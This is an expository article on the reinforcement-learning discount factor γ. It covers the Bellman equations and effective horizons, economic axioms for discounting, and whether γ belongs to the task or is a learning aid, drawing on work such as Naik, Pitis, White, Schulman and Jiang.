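# The discount factor in reinforcement learning: part of the task or a setting chosen by the designer?

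## What the discount factor does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most total reward over time. The reward is a number the agent receives from its surroundings, called the environment, after each action. Most versions of the method give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 written γ (gamma). At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step late and as about 3.5 if it comes ten steps late. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 delay makes no difference.

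### States, policies and values

Most of the theory is based on a model called a Markov decision process. For a controller that cools a data centre, the state is the set of temperatures together with the computing load, an action is a fan setting, and the reward might be the negative of the electricity bill, minus a large penalty for overheating. For every state and action, the model specifies the probability of each possible next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be random, assigning a probability to each available action.

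Episodic tasks, such as a game of chess, end and start again, while continuing tasks never end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and cooling a data centre as examples of continuing tasks. The plain sum of rewards in an episode is finite because an episode contains finitely many rewards, but in a continuing task the sum can grow without limit.

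The sum that the agent learns to maximise is the return. With discounting, it is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the action the agent takes now. Everything after the first term is γ times the return that starts one step later. So the return now equals the next reward plus γ times the next return. That recursion depends on the weights being powers of γ. A discount function is any rule that gives a reward's weight as a function of its delay, and other discount functions, the hyperbolic one among them, do not split up so neatly.

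The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The value function lists this number for every state. Taking the expectation of the recursion above yields the Bellman equation:

v(s) = expected value of [R + γ·v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, R the next reward and s′ the next state. A second version describes the best possible behaviour. Write q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

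q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ·max q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. An agent that knows q needs no further planning, since the best action in any state is the one with the highest q.

Two families of methods solve these equations. Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities and rewards, and it updates all states and actions in each sweep (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Reinforcement learning uses sampled experience and updates its estimate for the current state and action.

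The simplest sampled method is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent compares its old estimate V(s) with R + γV(s′), a slightly better-informed estimate of the same thing, and moves the old one a fraction α of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Q-learning applies the same idea to actions. Its target is R + γ·max Q(s′, a′), so it can learn the best policy's values even while the agent follows a different policy, such as trying actions at random.

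Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network, and the algorithm changes its parameters to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Many of these methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return. γ enters these methods through the returns and the critic's estimates.

In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with one entry per state. Large problems have too many states for this, so the agent represents values or policies with a limited model such as a neural network, which is called function approximation. Its purpose is to let experience in one state inform estimates for similar states, but correcting one estimate can also make another less accurate.

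### Two technical jobs

A discount factor γ below one keeps the return finite when rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds M in size, the return cannot exceed M(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals M/(1 − γ). An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, but its discounted return at γ = 0.99 is 100.

A discount factor below 1 also guarantees that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, whatever the size of the environment. In an environment with a single state and a reward of 1 per step, the equation is v = 1 + γv, and its solution is v = 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 1, the equation becomes v = 1 + v, which has no solution. If γ is 1 and the reward is 0, the equation becomes v = v, and every number is a solution.

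When γ is below 1, the Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses at the value function closer together. If two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state, then subtracting one updated guess from the other cancels the expected rewards and leaves γ times an average of the gaps at the next states. That average cannot exceed d, so the updated guesses differ by at most γd in every state. The version of the update that takes a maximum over actions obeys the same bound, because two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so any starting guess converges to the true values, which are the update's only fixed point.

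Discounting is one way to guarantee that a policy has a unique value function, but some tasks do not need it. Zhao (2025) states in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a given policy's value function exists and is unique if γ is below one or if the policy is bound to reach a terminal state from every state. Zhao relies on the second condition to compute how many steps a policy needs to get from one state to another. Zhao sets every reward to −1 and γ to 1, and the calculation converges because episodes in those environments almost surely end.

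The contraction argument also assumes that value estimates are stored in a table, with a separate entry for each state. When a neural network replaces the table, updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the argument no longer guarantees convergence, whatever the value of γ.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The usual summary of a discount factor is its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is a rule of thumb. At the values of γ below, roughly 63 to 65 per cent of the total weight falls within the horizon and the rest lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a more exact family of horizons, each being the number of steps that covers all but a share ε of the total weight. When the weights are powers of γ, this number is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives a half-life, the delay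 at which a reward's weight has dropped by half.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon (steps) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half-life (steps, before rounding up) | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| Steps that hold 99% of the weight | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
| Effective horizon at 15 decisions a second | 0.7 s | 6.7 s | 67 s |
| Sweeps that guarantee a tenfold cut in error | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |

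The last row follows from the contraction. Each extra nine in γ makes the horizon ten times longer and the number of sweeps needed for the guarantee about ten times larger.

The discount factor applies per step, so the fourth row depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second with γ = 0.99 looks about 7 seconds ahead. If it makes 60 decisions a second with the same γ, it looks less than 2 seconds ahead, even though the game and the machine have not changed. To keep the original horizon, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.9975.

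Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, met this problem when they trained controllers for a simulated engine in which detonation waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. They varied the time between decisions, Δt, from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time. For the controllers that adjusted pressure separately in different parts of the ring, they fixed the horizon in physical time, T, at 10 units and computed γ as 1 − Δt/T. This gives a γ of 0.975 at the shortest interval and 0.2 at the longest. Both values represent the same horizon of 10 time units, though a γ of 0.2 would look very short-sighted in most papers. Training went better with γ adjusted to the interval than with one γ for all intervals.

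Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, tried the other natural correction, raising γ to the power of the new interval divided by the old one. The two rules nearly agree when the interval is short compared with the horizon, but differ more at longer intervals. For example, if γ is 0.975 at an interval of 0.25, the power rule gives 0.44 at an interval of 8, while the other rule gives 0.2. Their main test was a simulated reaching task with γ = 0.99 at one decision every 16 milliseconds, a horizon of 1.6 seconds. With PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, rescaling γ together with a second decay parameter helped when decisions came less often but hurt when they came more often. Farrahi and Mahmood suggest that the learning signal may become noisier as more samples enter each estimate. They advise leaving γ at 0.99 when decisions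 come more often, which gives a horizon of 0.4 seconds at one decision every 4 milliseconds.

The γ that preserved the horizon in real time did not always produce the best agent. Farrahi and Mahmood judged agents by their undiscounted total reward, so their experiment has two discount factors, an evaluation discount of 1 and a learning discount below 1 that the algorithm uses during training.

### A choice that turns on γ

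Naik and colleagues use a small continuing task to show why the discount factor matters. The agent's only decision is whether to go left, for a reward of +1 immediately, or right, for +2 on the fifth step. If both routes return it to the start after five steps, it faces the same choice forever.

The left loop gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and repeats, while the right loop gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2. On the first lap, the left reward has weight 1 and the right reward has weight γ⁴, so left is worth 1 and right is worth 2γ⁴. Including all later laps multiplies both values by 1/(1 − γ⁵), which doesn't change which is larger. The agent therefore goes right only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. The right loop's first lap is worth 0.82 at γ = 0.8, so the agent goes left, and 1.31 at γ = 0.9, so the agent goes right.

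The average rates are 0.2 per step on the left and 0.4 on the right, and neither depends on γ. Over a thousand steps, the agent with γ = 0.8 collects 200 and the agent with γ = 0.9 collects 400. Each agent's choice is optimal for its own γ. Given enough experience, tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.8 would find the left loop, which does have the higher discounted return at that value. Naik and colleagues conclude that γ is more than a tuning parameter for algorithms of this type, because changing it changes the problem that the algorithm solves. The threshold also depends on the environment. If the larger reward came on the fiftieth step of a fifty-step loop, with the left loop equally long, γ would have to exceed about 0.986 for the agent to choose the right loop.

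Raising γ can switch the agent's choice more than once, although it does so only once for the two loops. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². This return is close to zero when γ is tiny, because the gain is heavily discounted, and when γ is near one, because the loss nearly cancels the gain. It peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The agent takes the left branch at very low and very high γ and the right branch in between.

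Discounting can also create a preference for speed where the rewards contain none. Zhao gives the example of a navigation task whose only reward is +1 at the goal. Without discounting, the agent gets the same return whenever it arrives, so it has no reason to hurry. With discounting, each extra step reduces the return. A designer could also encourage speed at γ = 1 by giving a reward of −1 for each step, so the preference can be expressed through either the rewards or γ.

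### Where the formula came from, and who sets the number

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937, before machine learning existed, as a model of how a person weighs consumption at different times. Well-being k periods away gets weight 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ, where ρ works like an interest rate. This makes γ equal to 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.95 per year.

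Economists before Samuelson explained saving and spending by several motives, including self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the desire for immediate pleasure. Samuelson's 1937 model combined these into a single parameter, according to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002). Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest, rather than to evidence that it was true. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fiévet, 2022) argues that Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure utility, and that his account of choice over time was a by-product.

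The same weights reappeared in the dynamic programming of the 1950s, where they had the mathematical uses described above, and reinforcement learning builds on that work. Samuelson had used ρ to describe how patient a person was. Rawat contrasts economists, who try to recover people's objectives from data, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and look for a good policy. An untrained agent has no patience or impatience to measure, so the designer chooses a value, such as 0.99.

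Researchers disagree about whether γ belongs to the task or is the designer's choice. Zhao holds that it should ideally come from the task, because it reflects the task's objective, but concedes that deep reinforcement learning often runs more stably with a lower γ even when the objective includes no discounting. Farrahi and Mahmood take the task to have γ = 1 and treat any lower value as a surrogate for it. Naik and colleagues argue that agents in continuing tasks should maximise average reward instead of discounted reward. If γ = 0.8 is part of the task, the agent that circles the left loop has solved it, but if somebody chose 0.8 to make learning easier, the agent is losing half the reward it could have had.

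## The view that discounting belongs to the task

On the view that γ belongs to the task, it records how much more somebody wanted the left loop's early reward than later reward, so an engineer who raises γ to collect extra reward is solving a different problem from the one posed. One argument for this view comes from decision theory, where a discount factor follows from conditions on preferences. A simpler argument is that later rewards may never arrive.

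### Koopmans's axioms

Samuelson had called the discounting formula arbitrary. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, found conditions on preferences that lead to it. Koopmans considered a person or social planner who ranks endless streams of consumption (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), one entry per period. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the two conditions that do most of the work:

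- **Independence.** Consumption from the third period onwards has no effect on how the person trades off today against tomorrow.
- **Stationarity.** If two streams begin with the same consumption, then deleting that shared first period and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the ranking unchanged.

The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates stationarity with apples. A planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

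Together with continuity, these conditions make the value of a stream a sum, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …, with a separate function for each period. If two streams share their first period, their ranking depends only on u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …. When that period is dropped and the rest moves one period earlier, the ranking depends on u₁(x₂) + u₂(x₃) + …, and stationarity requires it to stay the same. Two such sums can represent the same preferences only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from constants. Each period's function is therefore the previous period's function multiplied by the same γ, so the weight at delay t is γ to the power t. Hyperbolic weights violate stationarity because the ratio between neighbouring weights changes with the delay.

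Koopmans derived impatience from the requirement that the planner rank endless streams while still caring about the first period. If γ were 1, a stream with a constant positive utility would have an infinite total, and improving its first period could not make the total any larger. Bleichrodt and colleagues use a condition they call tail robustness, under which a sufficiently remote future hardly affects a preference. They prove that their full set of conditions holds exactly when a discounted sum represents the preferences, and that its γ is unique and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their version also allows unbounded utility, which the original axioms had unintentionally ruled out.

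There is also an ethical reason to require that the first period count. As HET Website explains, a planner who ignored any single period could starve the first generation in return for a tiny gain to every later one. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, described another way to avoid that conclusion. In 1928, Frank Ramsey compared only those paths that approach a benchmark quickly enough, and treated every period equally among them. Impatience is thus needed to rank every possible endless stream, but a designer who compares a smaller set of policies may not need it.

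Stationarity is the weaker point. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it the most critical empirical condition in the model, and its failures in experiments led economists to hyperbolic discounting, which a later section covers. Constant discounting also has odd consequences in economic models. Becker and Boyd (2002) note in *Recursive Utility* that unless all households share the same discount factor, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital while the others spend their wages servicing debt. They also survey weaker assumptions, under which the value of a consumption stream depends on current consumption and the value of the rest of the stream, and impatience can vary with the path of consumption. Dynamic programming still works under these assumptions, so an economist can insist on consistent planning without accepting a constant γ.

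### A factor for each state and action

Koopmans's streams contain no chance events and no actions. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) adapts the argument to an agent that acts under uncertainty. The agent ranks "prospects", each a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis avoids ranking sequences of events alone because a sequence that turned out well may have involved a serious risk, and it is unclear whether the ranking should count what happened or what could have happened.

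Preferences over prospects, and over lotteries among them, must satisfy seven axioms:

1. **Asymmetry.** If the agent prefers p to q, it does not also prefer q to p.
2. **Negative transitivity.** If it does not prefer p to q, or q to r, then it does not prefer p to r.
3. **Independence.** Mixing p and q with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, preserves the preference between them.
4. **Continuity.** If p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
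5. **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions.** Two policies that produce identical behaviour from a state are equally good there, whatever they prescribe for situations that never arise.
6. **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks plans for the future the same way just before and just after it takes its current action.
7. **Horizon continuity.** Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes ever closer in utility to following the first policy forever, as n grows.

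The first four are a version of the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they supply a utility function U. Dynamic consistency then implies that utility before the action and expected utility after it rank all future plans identically. One must therefore be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The constant acts as the reward, and the multiple acts as the discount:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · expected value of U(s′, Π)

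Here Π is the policy the agent follows after action a. This is the Bellman equation with a separate factor Γ for each state and action, and the axioms don't require those factors to be equal.

Pitis shows the difference with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. The agent can drop down one path at a time but cannot climb back. The middle column below gives the utilities Pitis assigned. The last column gives the values in a three-state model with γ = 0.9, whose rewards fit the first five rows exactly.

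| Plan | Assigned utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From middle, drop to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| From middle, stay one step, then drop | 70 | 70 |
| From high, drop to middle, then to low | 70 | 70 |
| From high, stay one step, then drop twice | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

The second and third rows give 70 = r + 0.9 × 80 for a step along the middle path, so the reward r is −2, and −2 at every step forever is worth −20. For the high path, the reward is −3 per step and the total is −30. Under this model, the middle path is therefore worth more than the high one, the reverse of the assigned order. Changing γ doesn't help, because the middle path is worth 10 more at every γ below one. Separate discount factors solve the problem. With Γ = 0.875 for staying on the middle path, 0.5 for staying on the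 high path and 0.9 elsewhere, suitable rewards reproduce every number in the middle column.

A discount factor can even exceed one. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, where its best plan is worth 80. Let the reward be 25 and Γ be 1.2. The utility of trying to stay then satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives U = 182.5. The sum is finite because the agent stays on the high path only half the time, so the future value of staying is multiplied by an average of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per step. The economists Meyer and Epstein had earlier derived nearly the same equation, but with the factor capped at one because they assumed that every conceivable sequence has a bounded utility. Pitis replies that an agent need not value sequences that cannot occur, such as a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

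Pitis doubts fixed discounting as a model of human preferences because the seven axioms allow a fixed γ but do not require one. The Markov decision process began as a model of particular tasks (Richard Bellman's 1957 study arose from a problem about replacing equipment), and researchers later used it to represent human preferences in general without showing that it could. Pitis puts little weight on evidence that people discount inconsistently, since people break many rules of rationality. The cliff utilities are invented, so they show only that preferences can be reasonable without fitting any single γ, not how often real preferences are like this.

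### An axiom about delay

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences make the hypothesis true.

Their agent ranks probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. They add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference to the usual expected-utility axioms. Let A and B be two histories, and let t be a single step (one observation and one action) that could come before either. Under this axiom, putting t before both histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. Strength of preference can be expressed through lotteries, so if γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between a coin toss that yields either "t then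 A" or B and a coin toss that yields either "t then B" or A. This means the agent doesn't mind which history the extra step delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

The theorem, which Bowling and colleagues also formalised in the proof checker Lean, states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward r and discount γ give

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. The reward is unique up to its unit of measurement, and the discount is the function for which the new axiom holds. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises total or average reward. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 at certain steps gives episodes. The choice among these objectives is thus a fact about the preferences, which is about as strong a statement of the task view as mathematics could supply.

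Bowling and colleagues prove that the extra axiom, without the cap at 1, amounts to a requirement that adding the same first step to two histories never change which one the agent prefers. This excludes goals that depend on how earlier and later actions fit together, such as a wish to take different actions in two successive states. The standard axioms are also restrictive. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward function can therefore encode only goals that contain no incomparable values. A designer who cannot rank a gain in safety against a gain in speed does not yet have a reward function or a γ.

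Bowling and colleagues also cover the usual case in engineering, where the preferences belong to a designer rather than the agent. The designer can then multiply each reward by its discount before the agent receives it, and the agent adds up the discounted rewards. In that arrangement, γ is part of the goal but not a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

Survival offers a reason for discounting that needs no axioms about taste. Suppose that rewards count equally whenever they arrive, but after each step the task ends with probability 1 − γ and yields nothing more. The first reward is certain to arrive. The second arrives only if the task survives one chance of ending, which has probability γ, and the third only if it survives two, with probability γ². The expected total is

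E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

where each expectation refers to the reward the agent would get if the task were still running. This is the expected discounted return of the same task without the random ending. Every policy has the same value in both versions, so the best policy is the same too. The average lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives the effective horizon a literal meaning: at γ = 0.99, the task lasts 100 steps on average.

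On this reading, a designer can measure γ. If a probe's transmitter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing permanently at each step, γ is 0.9999. The hazard rate also determines how γ should change with the length of a step. The probability of surviving two steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one, so a step twice as long should be discounted by γ². Farrahi and Mahmood tested this power rule.

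The equivalence holds only if the chance of ending is known, constant and unaffected by the agent's actions, and the end is worth zero. (An uncertain hazard rate produces a different discount function, as the section on hyperbolic discounting explains.) Even then, the two versions agree only on average. An agent that earns 1 per step has a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. With random endings instead of discounting, its return also averages 100, but the standard deviation is about 99.5, because some runs stop almost immediately and others last for hundreds of steps. A risk-averse designer would not treat the two as the same task.

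### Termination and γ as one object

If the chance of ending depends on what the agent does, γ must too. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives every transition its own discount, γ(s, a, s′). A reward's weight is the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. White separates the environment (states, actions and transition probabilities) from the task (rewards, discounts, the set of policies under consideration and a weight for how much each state matters). Two tasks can therefore share an environment and differ only in γ.

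An episode then ends wherever γ is 0. In White's smallest example, an agent moves along a chain of three states with a reward of −1 per step, and moving right from the third state completes the episode. The textbook treatment adds an artificial final state where the agent stays forever and receives no reward. White instead sends the agent back to the first state and sets γ to 0 on that transition and to 1 on all others. The product of discounts is 0 from then on, so nothing in the next episode affects the value of this one. The temporal-difference target for the last step, R + γV(s′), therefore reduces to R. Episodic and continuing tasks can use the same algorithm. White proves that the value update remains a contraction, in a suitably weighted measure of error, if the policy sometimes makes a transition with a discount below 1.

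The same device covers options, such as "walk to the door", which are sub-policies with their own stopping rules. If an option stops in state s′ with probability β(s′), its discount is 1 − β(s′). The device also covers random endings. White shows that when the discount on a transition is random, only its average enters the value equation, so a discount that equals 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise gives the same values as a constant 0.99.

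White's main demonstration is a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Each step costs 1 apart from a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning costs a little extra, and twice as much with a passenger aboard. White set γ to 0.99 in general and varied it at the pickup:

- With γ = 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the cheapest route to the passenger and ignored which way it would then be facing. The trip cost 8.
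- With γ = 0.1 at the pickup, enough of the later cost leaked through for the taxi to arrive facing a better way. The trip cost 7.7.
- With γ = 0 on every entry to the pickup square with the passenger aboard, the taxi never delivered anyone. It drove one square away and came back, over and over, because each return cut off the cost of the remaining journey.

The last taxi shows how much γ can affect what a task rewards, since a zero in the wrong place did as much damage as a badly designed reward. The other two are harder to reconcile with the view that discounting belongs to the task. No passenger or taxi firm wants the journey after the pickup to count for a tenth as much as the journey before it. White chose 0.1 because it produced better trips, and compared policies without discounting, by completed pickups and drop-offs and the extra cost of turning over 100 steps. In theory, a constant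 γ should have led to the same route as the 0.1 setting, but numerical imprecision prevented this. White recommends subtasks of this kind partly as a way to improve learning. So although γ is part of the task specification here, its value was chosen for engineering reasons.

### Which number?

Koopmans's axioms hold for a planner with γ = 0.5 and for one with γ = 0.999. They guarantee that a consistent planner has some discount factor, and the designer still has to find out which. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm for this. It ranks outcomes, finds the lotteries at which the designer is indifferent, and computes the discount for a step t as

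γ(t) = u(t, t)/u(t) − 1

where u(t, t) is the utility of the step happening twice in a row. If one delivery is worth 10 and two in succession are worth 19, γ is 0.9. (For a step worth nothing the fraction is 0/0, and the designer has to compare histories in which something else follows the step.)

It is hard to elicit a designer's preferences precisely enough to determine γ. Suppose a designer can have one delivery for certain or take a gamble that yields either two in succession or nothing. The gamble breaks even at a 50.25 per cent chance of success if γ is 0.99 and at 50.03 per cent if γ is 0.999. Hardly anyone could feel that difference, yet the effective horizon is ten times as long at the higher value. Pitis similarly objects that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10 per cent, and also concedes that people have no obvious way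 to express preferences over abstract prospects. Questions about long delays distinguish values of γ more clearly. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.999 and almost none at 0.99, and a designer can probably tell which is closer to their own preference.

Observing what the designer would do cannot replace asking the designer. Pitis proves that for any γ at least 0 and less than 1, some reward function makes the designer's best policy optimal and reproduces its utility exactly. Even γ = 0 works if the reward for each action already includes the value of everything that follows from it. But the designer would need to have already solved the problem to write such rewards, and the rewards can still misrank suboptimal policies, as in the cliff example. The result also narrows the claim that γ belongs to the task, because γ has a definite meaning only alongside a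 particular reward function, and the two together specify what the designer wants.

A warehouse robot might earn 1 for each parcel it delivers and make one decision a second. If the owner discounts income at 5 per cent a year, γ is about 0.9999999985. If the robot fails for good once every 30 days on average, γ is about 0.9999996. If a mechanic can repair it, later rewards aren't lost, so the breakdown belongs in the model as a period without deliveries. Customers' dislike of waiting is a reason to penalise late parcels, which changes the rewards but not γ. None of these considerations justifies a γ near 0.99. At that value, one parcel now would be worth more than five quadrillion parcels an hour from now, which doesn't match any warehouse owner's preferences. But the owner's true γ would be of little use to the algorithm, because at 5 per cent a year the contraction bound guarantees a tenfold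 cut in error only after about 1.5 billion sweeps.

For a video game in which the player's result is the total score, γ under the task view is 1 on every step and 0 when the game ends. A point in the last minute counts as much as one in the first. The game's scoring cannot justify γ = 0.99, so designers who train agents on such games with that value have to justify it by how the agent learns.

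## The view that discounting is an aid to learning

A designer who wants the highest total score but trains with γ = 0.99 has an evaluation discount of 1 and a learning discount of 0.99. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat the evaluation discount as a fixed part of the problem and the learning discount, which they call the guidance discount factor, as a setting the designer can choose. On this view, a learning discount of 0.99 is a good choice if the resulting agent scores more points, whether or not anyone prefers early points to late ones.

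*Reinforcement Learning Tutorial 7, Week 8* (Andreadis and Herrmann, 2025) asks students whether γ is part of the problem or a training setting, and its model answer is "arguably, both". In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) say the answer depends on the designer's objective. γ is part of the problem if the objective is a discounted return, but if it is an undiscounted or long-horizon return, a γ below one is a choice about estimation.

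### Noise in the return

Suppose that each reward carries independent noise with variance σ². Discounting multiplies the noise at delay t by γ to the power t, and therefore its variance by γ to the power 2t. The variance of the whole return is

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²)

This is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at 0.99 and 500σ² at 0.999.

The noise matters when the agent compares actions. Suppose one action raises the next reward by σ and has no later effect. An agent that averages sampled returns for that action and for an alternative needs about 42 samples of each at γ = 0.9 before the difference is twice its standard error. It needs about 400 at γ = 0.99 and 8,000 with an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps. Nearly all of those 8,000 are needed to average out noise in rewards that the action did not affect.

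But discounting also removes signal when an effect arrives late. Take an action that earns 1 now and costs 3 a hundred steps later, for a true effect of −2. At γ = 0.9 the later loss has almost no weight, so the action looks worth +1, and no amount of data will correct that. At γ = 0.99 the action comes out at about −0.1, which has the right sign, but the return's noise has a standard deviation of about 7σ. (Rewards in real tasks are rarely independent. If good steps tend to follow good steps, the variance rises even faster with γ.)

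### Generalised advantage estimation

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) built this trade-off between bias and variance into policy-gradient methods. The paper defines the task as maximising the undiscounted total reward and introduces γ only to reduce variance. Its method estimates an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

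To see what γ leaves out, they define a response function χ(l). It is the expected reward l steps after taking the action, minus the expected reward at the same delay if the policy had chosen as usual. The discounted advantage is then

χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + …

A γ below one mostly removes the responses that come much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action. This does little harm if the action no longer has much effect on rewards by then. In the example above, it still had an effect, with a response of −3 at a delay of 100.

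The agent cannot observe the response function, so it combines sampled rewards with a critic V. At each step it computes the temporal-difference error, δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s), and then adds up the errors that follow an action:

estimated advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The extra setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one reward and the critic's value for the next state, so it has little noise but is biased by the critic's errors. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel and the estimate becomes the sampled discounted return minus V(s), which is noisy but has no bias from the critic.

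Although γ and λ appear as a product, they affect bias differently. With a perfect critic, lowering λ causes no bias, because the critic already accounts for everything after the next step. Lowering γ biases the estimate however good the critic is, because it changes the quantity that the critic estimates. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was lower than the best γ, and suggest that this is probably why. For balancing a pole on a cart, the best results came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged walker, they came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The walker made 100 decisions a second, so these values of γ gave horizons of one to two seconds, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. That seems plausible for walking, where a badly placed foot usually affects balance and speed quite soon.

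They consider bias more dangerous than noise. More samples reduce noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

### Why a short horizon limits overfitting

Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data and then follows the policy optimal in that model. With little data, some of the estimated transition probabilities will be wrong. A planner that looks far ahead chains many of these estimates together and tends to pick a plan that looks good because of the errors. Statisticians call this overfitting, and a common remedy is to choose from a smaller set of candidates.

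Lowering γ shrinks the set of candidate policies. Jiang and colleagues prove this by fixing the states, actions and rewards, letting the transition probabilities vary freely, and counting the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). As γ rises, the set can gain policies but never loses any.

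The proof works by slowing the environment down. It starts with an environment in which some policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, and alters it so that the state stays the same with probability 10/11 at every step and otherwise changes as before. In the slowed environment at γ = 0.99, every policy has exactly ten times its value in the original at 0.9. The same policy is therefore optimal and belongs to the set at 0.99 too. For γ close enough to one, the set contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, provided that the highest reward is not available everywhere. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

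They then bound the planning loss, meaning the largest shortfall in any state against the best policy when both are judged at the evaluation discount γₑ. If rewards lie between 0 and M, the agent knows them, and it has n samples of every state-action pair, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ M·[1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2M/(1 − γ)²]·√(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies at γ. The part before the plus sign is the price of looking less far ahead. It equals the difference between the two effective horizons times the largest reward, so it is 90M for γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9. The part after the plus sign is the price of planning with an estimated model. It shrinks as data accumulates and grows steeply with γ, both through the squared horizon and through the number of candidates.

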